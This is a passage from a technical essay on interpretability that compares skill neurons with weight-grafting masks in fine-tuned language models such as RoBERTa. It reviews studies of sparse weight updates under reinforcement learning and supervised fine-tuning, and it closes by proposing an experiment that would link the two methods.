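In larger language models, the evidence for new parts mostly concerns attention heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on worked mathematical solutions added many heads to a model's reasoning circuit. About half of them were in the circuit by step 100, and most stayed to the end. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on examples makes a new set of heads important, while reinforcement learning keeps 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit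 at its best score on the new task. But a head that is new to a circuit may have behaved the same way all along and become important only when later layers began to use its output.

Methods for comparing two models can also make features that existed before tuning look new. A crosscoder, one such method, learns a shared set of features for a base model and its chat version, and gives each feature a separate output vector for each model. If a feature's base-model vector has near-zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that this can be an artefact, because the usual training penalises the vectors' length and can shrink the base-model vector to zero even when the base model has the feature. Most of the apparently chat-only features in the standard crosscoder had problems of this kind.

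A fairly simple experiment would separate the three possibilities. One could fully fine-tune RoBERTa on MNLI, find the most predictive neurons, and measure how far apart their inputs to f are for two of the labels, both before and after training. One could then restore a single neuron's original K and measure again. This would not disturb the neuron's inputs, which come from earlier parts of the network. Suppose the gap was 1 before training, is 4 afterwards, and falls to 3 with the original K. Then 1 unit was there from the start, 2 came from changed inputs, and 1 came from the change in K.

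## How skill neurons relate to grafting masks over weights

Restoring one neuron's original weights in a fine-tuned model shows how much of fine-tuning's effect depended on changes to that neuron. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) started instead with the pre-trained model and looked for a small set of weight changes that would make it perform almost as well as the fully fine-tuned one. Fewer than 8,500 weights out of 85 million were enough for RoBERTa-base. Their method locates weight changes, while a ranking locates neurons, so the small number of weights doesn't necessarily mean that it locates a skill more precisely.

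### Learning a grafting mask

A grafted model mixes the weights of two models:

θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)

Here θ_pre is the list of the weights before fine-tuning, θ_ft is the same list afterwards, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The grafting mask γ contains a 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that keeps its pre-trained value. The weights marked 1 make up the graft region. For example, suppose fine-tuning changes three weights from 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 to 0.53, −0.35 and 0.11. With the mask 0, 1, 0, the grafted weights are 0.50, −0.35 and 0.10.

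Trying every possible mask would take far too long, so Panigrahi and colleagues used gradient descent. This needs values that can change gradually, so they wrote the mask as

γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S)

The starting mask, γ_base, selects the 0.001% of weights that fine-tuning changed most, or about 850. S has one adjustable number per weight, and σ maps each number to between 0 and 1. A weight's entry in the starting mask stays the same when its σ(S) is near 0 and flips when it is near 1, so the search can both add weights and drop them. The search begins with σ(S) near 0 everywhere and takes 100 gradient steps to lower the task loss.

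The final masks covered at most 0.01% of the weights, excluding the embeddings and the output layer, which Panigrahi and colleagues froze during fine-tuning. RoBERTa-base's twelve layers contain 85.05 million weights and biases, 0.01% of which is about 8,500.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on 13 tasks, using written prompts with a masked word and up to 4,096 training examples per label. The table compares their learned masks with two other ways of choosing 0.01% of the weights. FISH picks the weights with the most Fisher information in the pre-trained model, roughly those its predictions are most sensitive to. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for QQP, which is scored by F1, a combination of precision and recall.

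| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned mask | FISH mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

With 4,096 examples per label, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every task tested. With 64, they fell slightly short on three of the 13 tasks. GPT-2 needed five times the share of weights, 0.05%, and still fell short of 95% on three of twelve tasks, by at most two points.

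The pre-trained model can already do some of these tasks, which makes it easier to keep 95% of the score. The random masks give a good estimate of its score without the graft, because random grafts of this size evidently do almost nothing. On QNLI, even grafting a hundred times as many random weights gave only 50.7%. Relative to this baseline, the learned mask recovered all of fine-tuning's improvement on SST-2, 94% of it on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP. This is still a strong result, but on SST-2 the graft accounts for only about 15 of the 92 points, so most of what the model needed to classify film reviews was already in the other weights.

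### What the mask depends on

The results depend on the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Sparse grafts worked after single-task fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but not with AdamW, a popular alternative. They worked again with AdamW once Panigrahi and colleagues added an L1 penalty to the training loss:

0.001 × Σ |θ_ft − θ_pre|, summing over the weights

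This penalty discourages small changes to many weights. AdamW probably needs it because it rescales the gradients, so weights with small gradients can move nearly as far as weights with large ones. But this explanation is incomplete, because AdamW produced sparse grafts without the penalty when one model was trained on eight tasks at once.

Whether a skill occupies a small region of the weights depends partly on how the model was trained. More training data also required a larger region. With up to 50,000 examples per label, the masks covered 0.03% of the weights.

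Learning the mask is also a kind of training because it uses labelled examples. There are about 2^125,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights from 85 million, which gives the search a lot of freedom to fit a task. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that even networks with random weights can contain predictive subnetworks. On QNLI, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave the same answer 88.9% of the time, compared with about 76% if their errors were independent. This suggests that the graft reproduces much of what fine-tuning did, although any two good models will tend to fail on the same hard examples. Running the same search on weight changes from an unrelated task would be a better check.

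The grafted model can also generalise differently from the fully fine-tuned model. After training on QNLI, the fully fine-tuned model scored 62.1% at separating entailment from contradiction in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, while the grafted model scored 80.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues then trained only the weights in the graft region, starting from the pre-trained model. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.4% on QNLI but fell to 66.4% on SNLI. The same set of weights can evidently hold solutions that generalise very differently, so knowing which weights matter isn't enough to know what the model learned.

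Later work uses variations of this method. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) adds an L1 constraint to the mask and gets similar accuracy on twelve language tasks with RoBERTa-base. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) grafts whole layers from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned one with no further training. Each layer includes attention weights and feedforward neurons, so grafting whole layers can't show which of them matters.

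### An objection to skill neurons

Panigrahi and colleagues object that neuron activations depend on the input and on a large number of weights. For example, a neuron in layer 10 receives a vector shaped by nine earlier layers and its own layer's attention. The researchers wanted to describe a skill with a short list of weights that stays the same for every input.

This is a fair description of activations, but researchers who favour neurons have a good reply. A neuron's own weights are as fixed as the grafted ones, and the effect of a grafted weight also depends on the input. If grafting changes the input weight Kᵢⱼ by δ, it changes what the neuron receives by

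xⱼδ

where xⱼ is entry j of the token's vector. With δ = 0.1, the effect is 0.2 when xⱼ is 2 and nothing when xⱼ is 0. The value of xⱼ depends on the sentence and on the earlier weights, just as an activation does.

The grafted weights also need the rest of the pre-trained model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the region to zero instead of to their pre-trained values, the model failed without retraining, even when the region contained 90% of the weights. The short list of weights therefore describes how the fine-tuned model differs from the pre-trained one, but doesn't contain everything needed to do the task.

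Dependence on the input can be useful. If a model misjudges "not bad at all", a researcher needs to know what happened on that sentence, and a mask that is the same for every sentence can't show this. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) similarly notes that an ordinary graft simply creates a new model. Its method instead grafts chosen components at chosen token positions to test where in a text the fine-tuned weights matter.

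### Two methods with different questions

The table compares the original skill-neuron experiments with grafting.

| | Skill neurons | Grafting mask |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A feedforward neuron | A single weight or bias in any part of a layer |
| Question | Which activations predict the label? | Which weight changes recover the fine-tuned accuracy? |
| How researchers choose the units | By comparing activations with labels | By lowering the task loss |
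| Main intervention | Add noise to activations | Give chosen weights their fine-tuned values |
| What stays fixed | All of the model's weights | All other weights, at their pre-trained values |
| What the method needs | A model and a prompt | Two versions of a model with different weights |

The methods also offer different kinds of causal evidence. Adding noise to neurons measures how much the model's performance drops, while grafting shows that a set of weight changes is enough to improve the pre-trained model. Grafting disrupts the model less than suppression does because every other weight keeps its pre-trained value, which avoids the unusual effects of setting activations to zero.

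Grafting alone doesn't show that the region is necessary. One could test that by taking the fine-tuned model and returning only the region's weights to their pre-trained values. If accuracy hardly fell, the changes elsewhere would be enough to replace those in the region. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report this test. Their BitFit results show that training can improve the model through other weights, since BitFit reached 87.8% on QNLI by changing only biases.

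The two methods give similar results for related tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one RoBERTa on eight tasks together and learned a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped very little, though somewhat more for similar tasks such as SNLI and MNLI. Grafting one task's region mainly helped that task and a few similar ones, just as disturbing the neurons ranked for one task mainly hurt similar tasks.

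Some regions helped with other tasks in less intuitive ways. The MRPC region helped with QQP, but the QQP region did not help with MRPC, even though both are paraphrase tasks. The QNLI region also helped with QQP, presumably because both datasets contain questions. A shared region can therefore reflect the form of the input as well as the skill, which is also a risk when comparing neuron rankings.

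### Why prompt tuning gives grafting nothing to locate

Prompt tuning leaves every one of the model's own weights unchanged, so θ_ft = θ_pre and the formula becomes

θ_graft = θ_pre + γ ⊙ 0 = θ_pre

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts everything it learns in the soft prompt, so every grafting mask gives the same model. Grafting therefore can't locate the learned skill in the weights, even if prompt tuning were to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%.

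Extending the mask to cover the soft prompt might show which parts of the prompt matter, but it wouldn't show where RoBERTa stores the skill that the prompt brings out.

BitFit changes the biases, so a mask could choose among those changes, but it couldn't select any weights in Kᵢ or Vᵢ because BitFit leaves them frozen. The noise experiments on BitFit and adapter models therefore don't connect skill neurons with the grafts found after full fine-tuning, where those weights can change.

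Unlike grafting, the neuron search doesn't require a fully fine-tuned model. It can run on a pre-trained, prompt-tuned, fully fine-tuned or grafted model, as long as the experimenter chooses which tokens to read the activations on. A study that combines the two methods would still need full fine-tuning, because grafting requires it.

### How many neurons a mask could reach

A feedforward neuron in RoBERTa-base has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and one bias:

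768 + 768 + 1 = 1,537

A mask of 8,500 weights therefore has as many weights as about five and a half whole neurons. But grafting doesn't have to select whole neurons, so the mask's size alone doesn't show how many neurons it affects. If every selected weight belonged to a different neuron, the mask would include weights from 8,500 of the model's 36,864 neurons, or 23%.

About two-thirds of the weights that Panigrahi and colleagues counted belong to feedforward neurons, so a mask of 8,500 weights chosen at random would include about 5,700 feedforward weights. These would be spread over about 5,200 neurons, because some neurons would receive more than one. If a learned mask placed the same number of weights in far fewer neurons, that would be evidence that fine-tuning's useful changes are concentrated in particular neurons. Panigrahi and colleagues report how their masks are spread over layers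 and types of weight, but not over neurons.

Counting the neurons whose own weights the mask selects can also miss most of the neurons it affects. LayerNorm, which rescales the vectors passed between parts of the model, has one scale and one bias for each of the vector's 768 entries. Changing one scale in the LayerNorm before a feedforward layer changes an input to all 3,072 neurons in that layer, but the count would be zero because the scale is not part of any neuron's own weights.

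Researchers can also do the reverse and turn a list of neurons into a mask over weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) selects neurons in Gemma and trains only their input and output weights to reduce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. This mask includes every weight of a selected neuron, whereas a grafting mask can include one of a neuron's input weights and leave out its other 1,536 parameters. Training within the neuron mask also creates new values, while grafting reuses values from an earlier training run.

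### Where the methods point

Panigrahi and colleagues found grafted weights mainly in the middle layers for most tasks, but not for AG News. The value weights in self-attention, the first set of feedforward weights and the LayerNorm parameters stood out. Value weights determine what information attention carries from one token to another. The first feedforward weights are the neurons' input weights, K.

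Input weights and their biases make up a third of the counted weights, so a random mask would also include many of them. Value weights make up about 8%. LayerNorm parameters make up only 0.04%, so a random mask of 8,500 would include about four. Their prominence in the learned masks is the most surprising part of the result. The grafted LayerNorm parameters were also spread evenly across the layers, unlike most of the mask.

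Highly predictive neurons are mostly in the upper layers, as Ackermann and Ohmer found in both RoBERTa and T5's encoder. Grafting masks and predictivity can identify different layers without either method being wrong. A changed weight in layer 6 can alter the vectors that reach neurons in layers 7 to 12, and the label may become easy to read only after several of those layers have processed the altered vectors. A mask could then mark the layer where the change begins, even though the label is easiest to predict from neurons in later layers.

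But the difference in location alone can't show whether a graft works through skill neurons, because it would also appear if the highly predictive neurons had no effect. The middle layers might compute the answer, and attention could then spread it to upper-layer neurons that the model doesn't need. The comparison also mixes adaptation methods, since the neuron studies used prompt tuning and the grafting study used fine-tuning.

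### Sparse updates are not the same as sparse grafts

The size of a graft region measures how many of the weight changes from fine-tuning are needed to recover most of the improvement, not how many weights changed. Fine-tuning could change every weight and still leave a graft region of 0.01% of the weights.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, changed 85% to 94% of the weights. Reinforcement learning and related preference methods, which favour highly rated answers, changed only about 5% to 30%.

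They then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. For a method called PRIME, accuracy on a set of maths problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% when every weight could change. This resembles retraining a graft region, but these regions are thousands of times denser than Panigrahi and colleagues' masks. The changed weights were also distributed differently, with a fairly even spread over the layers and almost none in LayerNorm, which was prominent in the RoBERTa grafts.

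Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with low precision. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value after the step. A change shows up only if it is larger than roughly

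|w| / 256

where w is the weight. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, crossing it would take about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight, so small changes can add up until they cross the threshold.

Rounding may also explain why reinforcement learning seems to leave LayerNorm weights unchanged. LayerNorm scales start pretraining at 1, and a weight near 1 would need more than a thousand such steps to change visibly. Number formats could therefore account for part of the difference from the RoBERTa grafts. Mukherjee and colleagues don't test this explanation.

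In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) redid the count of changed weights using a threshold that grows with the size of the weight, because a fixed threshold can give misleading counts in bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

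The changes did follow a pattern, however. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on different data. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In the layer they report, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The starting model evidently influences which weights visibly change, even when the training data differ.

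Some studies come closer to connecting changed weights with neurons. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates on a few key neurons with strong activations, mostly in the intermediate layers. This conflicts with the even spread of updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that two models' updates to the same layer point in almost unrelated directions. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two training runs can change the same weights in different ways.

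A neuron that activates strongly isn't necessarily a skill neuron, because a skill neuron's activations must predict a task's labels. Mask patterns also need careful interpretation. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) examines masks that keep 40% of the updates from supervised fine-tuning, and plots the weights that feed each output feature as a row. In the first feedforward matrix, each row belongs to one neuron, so a dense row would mean the mask had selected many of that neuron's input weights. The clearest bands that Zhu and colleagues describe are in the attention matrices, where rows don't correspond to feedforward neurons.

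### Whether grafts work through existing neurons

One possible link between the two methods is that grafted weights change the input to existing neurons. For example, a neuron in an upper layer might already respond weakly to whether a sentence answers a question. Changes in the middle layers could increase that difference in the neuron's input, making its activation highly predictive without changing its own weights. No known study has tested this hypothesis on a graft.

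Alternatively, grafted weights may create new detectors by changing what a neuron responds to. The earlier equation for what tuning adds also applies here, with the primed symbols now standing for values after grafting. Most of what grafting adds would come from changed inputs, (Δ′ − Δ)·K, if it relies on existing neurons, and from changed input weights, Δ′·(K′ − K), if it creates new detectors.

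The locations of the grafted weights are compatible with both. Grafted value weights and LayerNorm parameters can affect a neuron only through its inputs, which favours reuse. But the masks also contain many of the neurons' input weights, so the graft changes K for some neurons. Those changes may also alter the inputs of later neurons, so one graft could do both.

The small size of the mask makes it unlikely that grafting replaces all of a new detector's input weights, which is one version of the second hypothesis. Each neuron has 768 input weights, so a mask of 8,500 weights could cover only eleven neurons, even if it contained nothing else. But a new detector might need fewer changes. If one entry of x strongly reflected the label, changing the single weight on that entry could make a neuron predictive.

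Ordinary fine-tuning does not work mainly by shifting the thresholds of existing neurons. If it did, grafting only the changed biases should recover most of the improvement, but Panigrahi and colleagues got poor results when they tried this. BitFit, which trains only the biases, nevertheless works well. The parameters that can learn a task are therefore not always the ones that ordinary fine-tuning uses for it.

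*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) and *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) summarise wider evidence that fine-tuning often reuses existing abilities, but most of that evidence isn't about sparse grafts or individual neurons.

The closest evidence for changed inputs comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO lowered the activations of toxic neurons in GPT-2 while barely changing those neurons' weights. The neurons could still produce toxic text. After DPO, multiplying the input weights of seven of them by ten raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, close to the original model's 0.453. But DPO made tiny changes throughout the model, and Lee and colleagues did not look for a sparse graft that would reproduce its effect.

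Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, did something like grafting, but with activations instead of weights. They used DPO to make three 7-billion-parameter models safer, and ranked feedforward neurons by how much their activations differed before and after DPO. They then had each earlier model write answers while copying in the later model's activations for the top 20,000 neurons (about 3% to 6% of the total). Their reported scores on the main test imply that this restored about 81% of the safety improvement for Gemma, 97% for Mistral and slightly more than all of it for Llama 2. Copying activations for random neurons from the same layers had no such effect.

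On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the same neurons restored 71% to 82%, still far more than the 2.5% to 24% that Yang and colleagues got with 256 toxic neurons in their study of DPO. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues changed about eighty times as many neurons and chose them by how much training had altered their activations.

This result makes it plausible that training can work through existing neurons, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed it. Chen and colleagues used a training method that multiplies each activation by a learned factor and leaves all the weights fixed, so no neuron could learn to detect something new. Copied activations also include the effects of changes in earlier layers. The same experiment after full fine-tuning could give a different result.

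### An experiment that would connect them

No known study has measured both skill neurons and a grafting mask on the same model. RoBERTa-base would be the obvious choice, since both methods began with it, and QNLI would be a good task. The learned mask raises its accuracy by 34 points over a random one, compared with about 15 points on SST-2. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Fully fine-tune RoBERTa-base on QNLI with SGD and a fixed written prompt. Learn a grafting mask, and keep the pre-trained, fine-tuned and grafted models.
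2. Rank the neurons in all three models by predictivity, reading activations on the same prompt tokens and at the masked position. Use some of the held-out examples to choose the neurons and the rest to score them.
3. Take the 100 most predictive neurons in the grafted model and look up their scores in the other two.
4. Count how many grafted weights belong to those 100 neurons, keeping K, b₁ and V separate. Compare the count with that for less predictive neurons in the same layers.
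5. Suppress the 100 neurons in the grafted model, and separately replace their activations with the ones they have in the pre-trained model on the same sentence. Do the same to equally active but less predictive neurons from the same layers.
6. Undo the grafted changes to the 100 neurons' input weights and biases, leaving the rest of the graft in place. In a separate run, undo the changes to the value weights and LayerNorm instead.

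Step 5 is the most important. Ordinary suppression would show whether the grafted model depends on these neurons, but the pre-trained model might depend on them too. Copying in the pre-trained activations removes only what the graft changed about them. If accuracy falls from 84.7% towards 50.7%, most of the graft's benefit depends on changes to these neurons' activations. If it stays near 84.7%, the benefit comes through other parts of the model, even if these neurons predict the label well.

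Step 6 then distinguishes reused neurons from new detectors. Suppose the neurons already scored 70% in the pre-trained model and rose to 84% after grafting. If they stayed near 84% when their original input weights were restored, but fell back to 70% when the changes to value weights and LayerNorm were undone, the graft would be changing the inputs of existing neurons. If they had started near 50% and returned there when their original input weights were restored, they would be new detectors. If both effects were present, the sizes of the falls would show roughly how much each contributed.

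The overlap count in step 4 should not be the only evidence. A graft made entirely of LayerNorm parameters would share no weights with any neuron, yet it could change the activations of thousands of neurons. A large overlap could also mislead, because a grafted weight might belong to a predictive neuron without being the reason that neuron is predictive.

The experiment should be run on several training samples and at least one other task. MNLI would be useful because neurons barely predicted its labels before tuning, which leaves more room for new detectors. The experiment would also be worth repeating with AdamW and an L1 penalty, since a link between grafts and neurons that appeared only with SGD might come from the optimiser.
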